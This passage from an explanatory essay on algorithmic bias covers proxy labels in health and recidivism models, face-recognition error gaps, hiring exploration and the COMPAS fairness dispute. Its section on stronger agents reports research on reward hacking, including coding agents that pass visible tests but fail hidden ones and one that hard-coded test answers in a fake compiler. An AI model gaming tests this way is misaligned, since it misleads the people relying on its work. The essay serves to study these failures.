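A simpler rule applies if the model's predictions are linear in *Z*. Engineers should leave *Z* out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more information generally does help, as the usual advice assumes. The rule depends on how *Z* relates to the true outcome, but nobody has recorded that outcome, so engineers have to know or assume something about how the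 data came about.

The study's recidivism analysis, based on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019, shows how much depends on such assumptions. Both models predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests, and the complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had no data on actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions and could not determine which was true. The simple model was better at identifying future offenders if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, while the complex model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to.

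Their health analysis has firmer evidence about the true outcome. They trained two models to predict costs, using artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, with statistical relationships like those in the real data. The complex model had 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race. The simple one had 128, all about current health. For each model, they then counted the patients it would enrol who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The simple model found more of these patients at every program size they tried, and also enrolled more Black patients.

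So a hospital that can't change its cost label may still do better by giving the model less information. An engineer can sometimes reduce the harm from a wrong objective without correcting it.

### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

Researchers have studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where *reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it measures success. The formula in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a flawed reward *r* into two parts:

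*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

Here *q* is how acceptable an answer really is, *s* is some irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour, such as a confident tone, and α is the weight on *q*. If α is 0.7, an answer with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 scores 0.69, while a worse answer with *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 scores 0.72. A weak system may never find the worse answer, while a stronger one finds it and learns to prefer it.

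*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more. The researchers built four simulated environments with nine misspecified rewards. They varied the size of the agents' models, how finely the agents could control their actions, how clearly they could observe their surroundings and how long they trained. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the true one. Greater capability did not have this effect with the other four. In four cases, a small increase in capability changed an agent's behaviour sharply, and tests on weaker agents would give little warning of such a change.

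Results from more recent tests on language models are mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

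Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program.

These results conflict less with the 2022 findings than they seem to. An agent that passes every visible test has nothing more to gain from exploiting them, so any extra ability is likely to show up in the hidden tests. The measure also mixes two kinds of failure. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly reward hacking. But an agent that tries to build a real database and can't make the parts work together will also pass the separate tests and fail the combined ones. Part of the improvement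 in stronger models may therefore come from greater competence rather than less reward hacking.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less reward hacking in larger models, but training on a reward that checked only the outcome was still counterproductive at the largest size, 32 billion parameters. A better reward improved results on average at every size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite relation to size in its own test environment, where reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain scale. It appeared together with signs that a model could predict what the evaluator would accept, which suggests that the smaller models weren't able to cheat.

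Comparisons between unrelated models do not separate the effect of size from differences in training, prompting and tasks, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes a better comparison, between two closely related DeepSeek models. The survey reports that the ordinary version exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and the version with additional reinforcement learning in 13.9%. This is evidence about the models' training more than their capability.

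So the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the risks "scale directly with model capabilities" is too simple. The hospital example suggests that results vary because a stronger system serves the intended goal better while it is still learning what the proxy and the goal have in common, but worse once it can gain more from the difference between them. The two health studies are better evidence about unequal treatment of groups, which none of these experiments measured.

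### What the label leaves out

Even a perfectly measured label can leave out some of what matters to the person making the decision, a problem that *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls *omitted payoffs bias*. A hospital with one place left in its program might have to choose between a patient with six chronic conditions who already has a good team of specialists and a patient with five who has nobody coordinating her care. A model that predicts illness perfectly will rank the first patient higher, though the program might do far more for the second.

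Omitted payoffs can produce biased outcomes if they matter more for one group. If patients without a specialist team are mostly Black, selecting patients by illness without considering how much the program could help them will disadvantage Black patients, even if the measure of illness is equally accurate for everyone. The hospital could add expected benefit to the target, but it would then have to estimate each patient's health with and without the program. Guerdan and colleagues point out that historical data contain only the outcome of the option somebody chose.

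In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the philosopher Eran Tal defines a related problem, target specification bias, as a mismatch between how decision makers understand the target and how the data represent it. The mismatch often arises because decision makers want to know what would happen in circumstances that never occurred.

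His main example is a 1995 project to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, trained a neural network that predicted deaths well. Another algorithm trained on the same records learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the records, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care.

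Suppose asthmatics have a 5% chance of dying because they get intensive care, but would have a 20% chance with ordinary care. Other patients get ordinary care and have a 10% chance. A perfect predictor of deaths will rate the asthmatics as half as risky as the other patients. If the hospital then gives asthmatics lower priority for admission, it takes away the treatment that lowered their risk.

Doctors cared about deaths, and the hospital had presumably counted them correctly, so the label was not a proxy in the way that cost is a proxy for illness. But the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, and the patients in the records had received different care. Tal argues that better labels alone cannot solve this problem. More records from the same hospital would repeat the pattern, and collecting the missing data directly would mean withholding intensive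 care from people with asthma.

Tal's argument also bears on the hospital program, although replacing costs with chronic conditions was a large improvement. A chronic condition normally enters a patient's record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Tal notes that doctors in the United States typically diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients. If the same is true of some chronic conditions, a model that predicts diagnoses will still underestimate Black patients' needs, though probably by less than one that predicts costs. In that case, even the 26.7% figure would be too low.

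Tal recommends copying the scientists who maintain atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. So the scientists study what disturbs each clock, estimate how far it departs from the ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. Developers of medical software could likewise state what they want to hold equal between patients, estimate how the records depart from it and report accuracy against that standard. This takes medical knowledge and methods for inferring causes. It also requires deciding which differences in care to remove, and patients, doctors and insurers might disagree about that.

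The pneumonia case therefore fits Pinker's diagnosis, but not the simplest version of it. The system predicted the recorded deaths well, but its objective was wrong. Choosing a better column in the data would not have fixed this, because no column contained the right target. Someone would have had to estimate it, and estimating it well takes capability. The researchers noticed the problem only because the second algorithm expressed what it had learned as readable rules, and doctors could explain why the one about asthma was there.

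## When biased outcomes come from insufficient capability

The hospital's software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so the problem was its target. Pinker's remark about unrepresentative samples covers the opposite case, in which nobody objects to the target but the system makes more errors for some groups. Face recognition is a good example because two photographs either show the same person or don't. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, therefore calls such a system biased if it makes more errors on some demographic groups than on the general population.

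### What a representative sample represents

Suppose a city is 90% group A and 10% group B. A random sample of 10,000 residents will represent the city accurately, with about 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. But a system trained on that sample may well serve group A better, because it has nine times as many examples from that group. A sample with 5,000 people from each group would misrepresent the city, but a system trained on it would probably serve group B better than the first system would.

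A firm's complete hiring file likewise represents its past decisions perfectly, including the unjust ones. So Pinker's remark is about capability only if "unrepresentative" means that the sample has too little information about some of the people the firm will use the system on.

Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential set of face photographs, was 77.5% men because researchers collected it from captioned news pictures. Including equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't guarantee equal information about them. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that the Asian and Indian faces are consistently larger in the frame. It is also unclear what the categories should be, for example whether Chinese and Japanese faces belong in one group or two.

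### Too few examples

Suppose a system makes mistakes about 20% of the people in a group, and a tester estimates that rate from a random sample of *n* of them. The estimate will differ from one sample to the next, typically by about one standard error:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true error rate.

With 10,000 people the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. With 100 people it is 4 points. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the tester will usually get between 19.2% and 20.8% with 10,000 people, and between 12% and 28% with 100.

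A small sample can make a group look better than it is as easily as worse, so small numbers alone don't explain why a system would underrate a group. They do make predictions about its members less accurate. In ordinary linear regression, fitting *k* weights from *n* examples raises the average squared error above that of the best possible formula by a proportion of roughly *k*/*n*, as long as *n* is much larger than *k*. With 20 weights, the increase is about 0.2% for 10,000 examples and at least 20% for 100. A firm that fits one formula to 10,000 people from group A and another to 100 from group B will therefore make noticeably worse predictions for group B, even if the two groups are equally predictable. The firm may not notice this if it has only another 100 people from group B to test the formula on.

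### Less informative features

More training examples don't help if the recorded information is a less accurate predictor of who is qualified in one group. Suppose half the applicants in each group are qualified, and a firm gives everyone the same test. In group A, 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones pass. In group B, the figures are 70% and 30%, perhaps because the questions use expressions less familiar to its members.

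Of the A's who pass, 90% are qualified, compared with 70% of the B's who pass. If the firm interviews only people with at least an 80% chance of being qualified, it will interview every A who passed and no B's, even though it wants only qualified staff and the groups are equally qualified. A million more results from the same test would only confirm these percentages, but a test that worked as well for group B as for group A would end the exclusion.

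Poor photographs can cause the same problem. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the examples of under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people. In both cases, the picture lacks detail the system needs, so the system is more likely to miss a true match.

### A model too simple for both groups

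A system can also have enough data and good features but be unable to represent how the groups differ. Suppose 900 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and half of each group hold a certain certificate. In group A, strong students take it, and 80% of those who have it would do well in the job, compared with 20% of those who don't. In group B, schools use it for struggling students, so only 20% of those who have it would do well, compared with 80% of those who don't.

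A model that considers only the certificate will prefer people who have it, because most of the data come from group A. It will be wrong about 20% of group A and 80% of group B, or 26% of all applicants. A model that can treat the certificate differently in each group will be wrong about only 20% of each. This second model has to know which group an applicant belongs to, so deleting the group column here would harm group B, whereas it helped that group in the example of the prejudiced managers.

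The simple model fails group B rather than group A because training counts every mistake equally and there are nine A's for every B. If the firm treated a mistake about a B as more than nine times as bad as a mistake about an A, the same model would prefer applicants without the certificate and fail group A instead. The model's limited capability creates the conflict between the groups, but the objective determines which group it fails. Pinker's division doesn't account for this kind of case, since only a better model would remove the harm, and changing the objective would shift it to the other group.

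### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) is the best-known evidence of unequal accuracy. It tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a system could score well on them while doing badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified their skin using a scale from dermatology. The table shows how often each system got the sex wrong.

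| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for them has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and chance can't explain a difference of this size. Face++'s errors were also concentrated among darker-skinned women. Dark skin alone doesn't explain those errors, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Separate averages for skin colour and sex would have understated how badly it did on darker-skinned women.

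The study tested systems that guess a person's sex, though people often cite it as if it were about face recognition, which is a different task. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft quickly and dramatically improved its results for Black women by balancing its data. That is good support for Pinker's view of bad samples, since the system got better at the same task.

### Face recognition tests since 2019

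NIST runs the most extensive tests of face recognition, on systems that companies submit voluntarily. Its 2019 study of demographic differences tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs. Biometric Update covered the study at the time in *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a cut-off. It can miss a true match or declare a false one. A missed match may only mean that someone has to try unlocking their phone again, but a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

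Missed matches have become much rarer. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2020 and 2025, error rates in NIST's face recognition tests fell by a factor of three for comparing two good photographs and by a factor of five for searching a large collection of mugshots. The rate of missed matches now differs relatively little between demographic groups.

False-match rates still differ greatly between demographic groups. In NIST's results from March 2025, the best-performing system's false-match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the top ten systems, the rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

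The most extreme ratios are the least reliable, because NIST has fewer photographs of narrow groups such as elderly West African women, and dividing one noisy estimate by another increases the noise. Countries may also differ in their cameras or in how often officials attach the wrong name to a photograph. The chief scientist of one leading company told the report's writers that the racial difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He knows the technology well, but his company sells it, whereas NIST's figures come from an independent test on photographs the companies have never seen.

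In *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, Grother (2026) reports that false-match rates still depend on demographic group for most submitted algorithms. In one example, about one in 16 searches for an East Asian woman falsely matched another East Asian woman, while the corresponding rate for Eastern European men was about one in 1,300.

### Which gaps have closed

As systems improve, the gap in error rates between groups can shrink in absolute terms without shrinking in relative terms. If a system's error rates fall from 4% for women and 2% for men to 2% and 1%, the absolute gap halves from two percentage points to one, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that absolute gaps are shrinking as systems improve, while relative gaps have narrowed at some companies and not at others.

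The paper tracked how the ratios of false matches changed over time for eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their systems. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three ratios, for region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios grew, and the other companies had mixed results. Since all eight make some of the most accurate systems in the world, general progress evidently doesn't equalise false matches automatically.

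This is partly because NIST sets each system's cut-off to give the same overall rate of false matches, so a generally better system misses fewer true matches rather than producing fewer false ones. The remaining errors can be as unequally distributed as before. An operator can instead use the improvement to raise the cut-off, which reduces false matches for everybody but need not change the ratio of false-match rates between groups.

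Better data probably explain some of the progress. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones, which is hard to explain without differences in training data. But in some experiments balanced data did not produce equal accuracy, and less balanced data sometimes gave fairer and better results. Hairstyles, beards and lighting may also matter. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of today's gap comes from the data.

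The gaps aren't inevitable, however. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that NIST found no detectable difference in false positives in six suppliers' search systems. The association represents the industry and chose the most flattering results, but even a few such systems show that engineers can do much better than the average.

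### How searches multiply a gap

In a search, the system compares one photograph with a whole database, so even a small false-match rate can cause many errors. Grother gives an example in which a database holds photographs of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. Members of the first group falsely match one another once in 100,000 comparisons, members of the second once in 10 million, and nobody matches across groups. If someone from the first group who isn't in the database walks past the camera, the chance of a false match is about 20,000 × 0.00001, or 20%. For someone from the second group, it is about 80,000 × 0.0000001, or 0.8%.

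The numbers also depend on whom the operator puts in the database and whom it searches for, which are choices about goals. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and deployed it mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Even a system with equal error rates across racial groups would have exposed more non-white customers to false accusations. The company also used poor photographs and didn't train its staff properly, so better software would have solved only part of the problem. US regulators banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

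People can't be relied on to catch the errors. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, had followed false facial recognition matches in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists notes that software tends to fail on faces that people also find hard, and that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately, possibly because they, like the software, have seen fewer examples of other faces. More accurate systems may cause more errors in total if organisations use them much more widely.

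### Learning about applicants a firm has rarely hired

A face recognition company with too few photographs of a group can collect more, but a hiring system's data depend on its own choices, because a firm learns how good an applicant is only if it interviews her. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) treats hiring as a balance between exploitation, which means choosing the kinds of applicant with the best record so far, and exploration, which means trying others to learn about them.

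Suppose a firm has interviewed 10,000 A's, of whom 20% succeeded, and 100 B's, of whom 18% did. A system that only exploits its current estimates will always choose A's and never learn more about B's. But the estimate for B's has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. If the true success rate of B's were 25%, a sample of 100 would still show 18% or less about one time in fifteen.

A system that explores can add a bonus for uncertainty, such as two standard errors, to each group's estimated success rate. Group A then scores 20% + 0.8% = 20.8%, and group B scores 18% + 7.7% = 25.7%, so the system interviews B's. If B's keep succeeding at 18%, the bonus shrinks, and after about 650 more interviews the system returns to A's. The firm will have found about 13 fewer successful candidates than if it had interviewed only A's. But if the true rate for B's is 25%, the firm gains 50 successful candidates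 per thousand interviews from then on, which it would never get from a system that only exploits.

Li and colleagues built a résumé-screening algorithm with such a bonus and compared it with ordinary predictive models, using records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Both approaches selected applicants who were more likely to be hired after an interview than those the company's screeners had chosen. But the ordinary models selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners had, while the exploring algorithm selected more. The exploring algorithm also learned more effectively about changes in applicant quality in simulations where the quality of different groups changed over time.

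The comparison with the screeners is the most relevant to Pinker's claim. A company that cared only about finding people it would want to hire could have done better while interviewing more people from under-represented groups, so its old proportions were partly due to poor selection. The results are weaker evidence that exploration beats exploitation, since the ordinary models also improved hiring rates. The researchers also had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, and they measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased.

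Li and colleagues' algorithm explores deliberately, as the inconsistent recruiters in Cowgill's field experiment had done by accident. Whether its advantage comes from a better objective or greater capability depends on how one describes the firm's aim. If the aim is to hire well over many years, a system that never learns about group B is bad at achieving it. But engineers usually train such a system only to predict outcomes from existing records, and it may be very good at that. In that case its stated objective is wrong, because it leaves out the value of learning. Either way, a firm has a reason to stop reproducing past inequities even if it does not set out to overcome them.

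### Using group averages where they are irrelevant

People can misjudge a group even when they have all the information they need about the individual. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017), in *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion*, tested this with a story about a charity that invites medical professionals to an event. The charity considers only whether someone is a doctor or a nurse, and doctors are more likely to be invited. In the story, as in common stereotypes, doctors are more often men and nurses more often women.

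If a person's profession is unknown, their sex helps predict whether the charity will invite them. Suppose the charity invites 90% of doctors and 10% of nurses, and that 80% of the men and 20% of the women are doctors, while the rest are nurses. A man then has a 74% chance of an invitation and a woman 26%. But a doctor has a 90% chance whether they are a man or a woman, because sex affects the invitation only through profession.

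The participants in the first experiment did not reason this way. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36. They rated a female nurse's at 5.58 and a male nurse's at 3.70. Cao and colleagues call this base rate intrusion, and found it again with race, nationality and age. Their experiments had 5,138 participants in total.

For comparison, other participants read about a factory that keeps intact spoons and discards broken ones, where metal spoons break less often than plastic ones. They also made mistakes, but they rated plastic spoons as less likely to be kept whether broken or not, while participants judging people gave lower ratings to whoever didn't fit the stereotype. Because the mistakes differed, a general difficulty with this sort of reasoning doesn't fully explain the results for men and women.

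The error nearly disappeared when the researchers made three changes at once. They removed the statement that more men than women would be invited, left out the explicit description of who usually becomes a doctor or a nurse, and identified each person individually. A female doctor then scored 5.51 and a male doctor 5.76, and the two nurses' scores were almost equal. Making only one or two of the changes was not enough. The original wording may have encouraged participants to think that sex was relevant, but Cao and colleagues argue that everyday life also encourages this.

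This counts as a failure of capability because the question had a correct answer that did not depend on what anyone wanted. The ratings are not enough to tell whether mistaken beliefs or prejudice caused the failure. The failure also supports Pinker's warning that human judgement is a low standard for machines to meet. A model trained on enough accurate records of the charity's invitations would learn to ignore sex when given the profession. If the records often listed the wrong profession, using sex would make the model's predictions more accurate, even though many people would consider it unfair.

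## Fairness criteria as goals and what each one costs

A firm that no longer wants to reproduce its past decisions has to tell its engineers what it wants instead, and someone has to define unfairness as a quantity before a training program can minimise it. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness criteria, formal conditions on how a system's decisions or errors fall across groups. Each addresses a reasonable complaint, but a system usually can't satisfy them all.

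### Three criteria

*Demographic parity* requires a system to select the same share of every group. The managers in the earlier hiring example violated it, since they hired 32% of the A's and 16% of the B's, with 500 applicants from each group. A firm can check this criterion without knowing who was qualified, so it is easy to apply, but a firm could also satisfy it by choosing A's carefully and B's at random.

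*Equal error rates* takes qualification into account. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the system rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The criterion requires both rates to be the same in every group, which computer scientists call equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the false negative rate to be the same.

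*Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. In *Fairness and Fallacy*, Downey imagines a tool that gives 100 women and 100 men a 30% risk of reoffending. If 20 of the women and 40 of the men reoffend, a judge who treats them alike will be too hard on the women. When a tool gives only two scores, high and low, calibration requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. The reoffending rate among people with high scores is the tool's precision.

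### Putting a criterion into training

Engineers can restrict training to rules that satisfy the criterion. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, describe this as a constrained version of the usual search for the rule with the fewest mistakes. For equal opportunity it looks like this, where *f*(*x*) is the system's decision about someone with file *x*, and *y* is the recorded label:

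minimise the average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), subject to *P*(*f*(*x*) = 1 | *y* = 1, group A) = *P*(*f*(*x*) = 1 | *y* = 1, group B).

Engineers can also allow some inequality but charge for it, by adding a penalty to the loss:

minimise the average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ × (the gap between the groups).

In the hiring example, the model that used the group column disagreed with 12% of the managers' decisions and selected 40% of the A's and no B's. A model that selects every qualified applicant disagrees with 16% and selects both groups at the same rate. If the gap is the difference in selection rates, the first model's total is 0.12 + 0.40λ and the second's is 0.16, so training will favor the second whenever λ is greater than 0.1. The managers' records don't determine whether λ should be 0.05 or 0.5, so somebody has to decide how much more disagreement with the records to accept for a smaller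 gap.

A third method is to change how the firm or court uses the scores, without changing the training. The New York bail researchers did this when they capped the number of minority defendants in jail.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these criteria became a public argument in 2016. Some American states inform decisions about bail and prison terms with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores each defendant's risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. It reported that COMPAS was racially biased because, among defendants who faced no new charges, Black defendants had received high scores almost twice as often as white defendants.

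A few months later the *Washington Post* published a reply that accepted ProPublica's figures but pointed out that a high score meant roughly the same chance of a new charge for Black and white defendants. The table combines Downey's figures with the base rates by race from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016), which analysed the same data.

| | Black | White | Men | Women |
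|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faced new charges (base rate) | 51% | 39% | 47% | 36% |
| High score, among those not charged again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% | about 32% | about 32% |
| Low score, among those charged again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% | 37% | 39% |
| Charged again, among those with high scores (precision) | 63% | 59% | 64% | 52% |

Both sides had their numbers right. By race, COMPAS comes fairly close to equal precision but is far from equal error rates. The reverse is true by sex, so a woman with a high score is less likely to face new charges than a man with one. Downey notes that the formula is a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone intended this pattern.

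The difference in error rates matters most when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a court jails everyone with a high score for twelve months and nobody with a low one. Chouldechova's formula gives the difference in average penalty as twelve months multiplied by the difference in error rates. Among people who would not have faced new charges, Black defendants would spend about 2.6 months longer in jail on average than white defendants. Among people who would have faced new charges, the difference would be 2.4 months. If a high score brought extra help instead, the same errors would favour Black defendants.

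Chouldechova also found that the racial difference in false positives persisted among people charged with minor offences who had similar numbers of previous offences, so it doesn't come only from defendants with long records. Equal error rates overall wouldn't guarantee equal rates within such subgroups, so someone would have to choose how finely to divide people before comparing them.

All these figures count charges rather than offences. If police charge Black residents more readily for the same conduct, a score that predicts charges with equal precision for both groups would predict crime with unequal precision. This possibility weakens the *Post*'s defence of COMPAS, but it also makes ProPublica's error rates less certain.

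### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.5, meaning that half of them reoffend, and a tool labels some of them high-risk with a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3. The tool correctly labels 350 of the 500 people who reoffend. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it labels high-risk, so it labels 500 people in all, including 150 who do not reoffend. Since 500 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 30%.

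If a second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 0.3 and the precision and false negative rate stay the same, the tool correctly flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend. It labels 300 people high-risk in total, 90 of whom do not reoffend. Since 700 people in this group do not reoffend, its false positive rate is only about 13%.

Chouldechova gives the general relationship, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and PPV is the precision:

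FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The base rate, the precision and the false negative rate together determine the false positive rate. For the COMPAS figures in the table, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones, which match the observed rates apart from rounding. The difference in base rates accounts for only part of this gap. If precision and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who went on to face charges.

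The designers could instead equalise the error rates. If both groups in the imaginary example have false positive and false negative rates of 30%, the tool labels 420 people in the second group high-risk, 210 of them harmless. Its precision falls to 50% in that group but stays at 70% in the first. A judge who knows this has a reason to take the label less seriously for members of the second group. If she does, she treats people with the same label differently.

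Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of a simple high or low. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of *z*, a share *z* belong to the positive class, for example those who will reoffend.
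- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who won't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let *u* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *v* the average score of people who won't. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, which gives *v* = (1 − *u*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). So *v* must be 1 − *u* in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and about 0.43 × (1 − *u*) in a group with a base rate of 0.3. The two balance conditions require *u* and *v* to be the same in both groups, and both equations can hold only if *u* is 1 and *v* is 0, meaning that everyone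 who will reoffend gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same average score, but that score is useless to a court because it doesn't distinguish one person from another.

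So greater capability makes the conflict less harmful, but only perfect prediction could remove it. If the tool in the earlier example improves to a precision of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the false positive rates fall from 30% and 13% to 10% and about 4%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 17 percentage points to less than 6, and far fewer harmless people in either group get a high score. The first group's rate is still 2.3 times the second's, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. Even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity, since it would label 50% of one group and 30% of the other. This is good evidence for the part of Pinker's claim that separates goals from intelligence, because two equally capable tools can satisfy different criteria, and a court would still have to choose between those criteria if it had a better tool.

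### Whether fairness costs accuracy

If the labels are accurate, a fairness constraint can't raise the best accuracy a system could achieve, and may lower it, because it only removes decision rules that training might otherwise have chosen. Suppose a court requires a tool to label equal numbers of people high-risk in two groups of 1,000, where 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will reoffend. Even with perfect foresight, the tool must make at least 200 mistakes. If it labels 500 people in each group high-risk, it wrongly labels 200 people in the second who won't reoffend. If it labels 300 in each, it misses 200 reoffenders in the first. Any number in between produces some mistakes of each kind, and the total is still 200.

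The cost can also be very small, as it was for the caps in the New York bail simulation.

If the labels are biased, a fairness constraint can raise true accuracy. In the hiring example, equal opportunity rules out the model that selected no B's, because it accepts all the A's the managers hired and none of the B's. Among the rules that satisfy the constraint, the one that agrees best with the records selects every qualified applicant from both groups.

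| Condition imposed in training | Matches past decisions | Matches true qualification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 84% | 100% |
| Equalized odds | 78% | 94% |

A criterion that sounds stricter can do less good when the data are wrong. Equalized odds does worse because it also requires equal false positive rates, which the firm has to measure on the biased records. The managers rejected 120 qualified B's and 40 qualified A's, so accepting everyone qualified appears to produce a much higher false positive rate for group B. To equalize the measured rates, the best rule the criterion permits also accepts about 57 unqualified A's.

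Blum and Stangl proved a general result of this kind. In one of their models, prejudiced labelling records some of group B's successes as failures. In another, some successful members of group B are missing from the data. Suppose 900 members of group B have promising files, and 600 of them would do well. If only a third of those 600 remain in the data, it will contain 200 successes and 300 failures among people with promising files. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that data rejects all of them.

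Equal opportunity prevents this if the missing people disappeared at random. The B's still recorded as successes are then as likely as before to have promising files, so the correct rule still accepts the same share of recorded successes in both groups. A rule that rejects all the B's would also have to reject all the successful A's, and when group A is large enough, that adds more errors than it avoids. Blum and Stangl conclude that constrained training can recover the most accurate possible rule even from badly corrupted data, so a firm that cares only about accuracy has a reason to train this way.

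Their proof assumes unlimited data, equal base rates, equally predictable groups and labels that aren't too noisy. Because base rates are equal, the conflict between criteria doesn't arise. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate rule available is itself fair and robust. But if the groups do differ and the labels are accurate, the same constraint may only make a system less accurate. A firm can't tell from the labels alone which situation it is in.

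### Two assumptions about what data show

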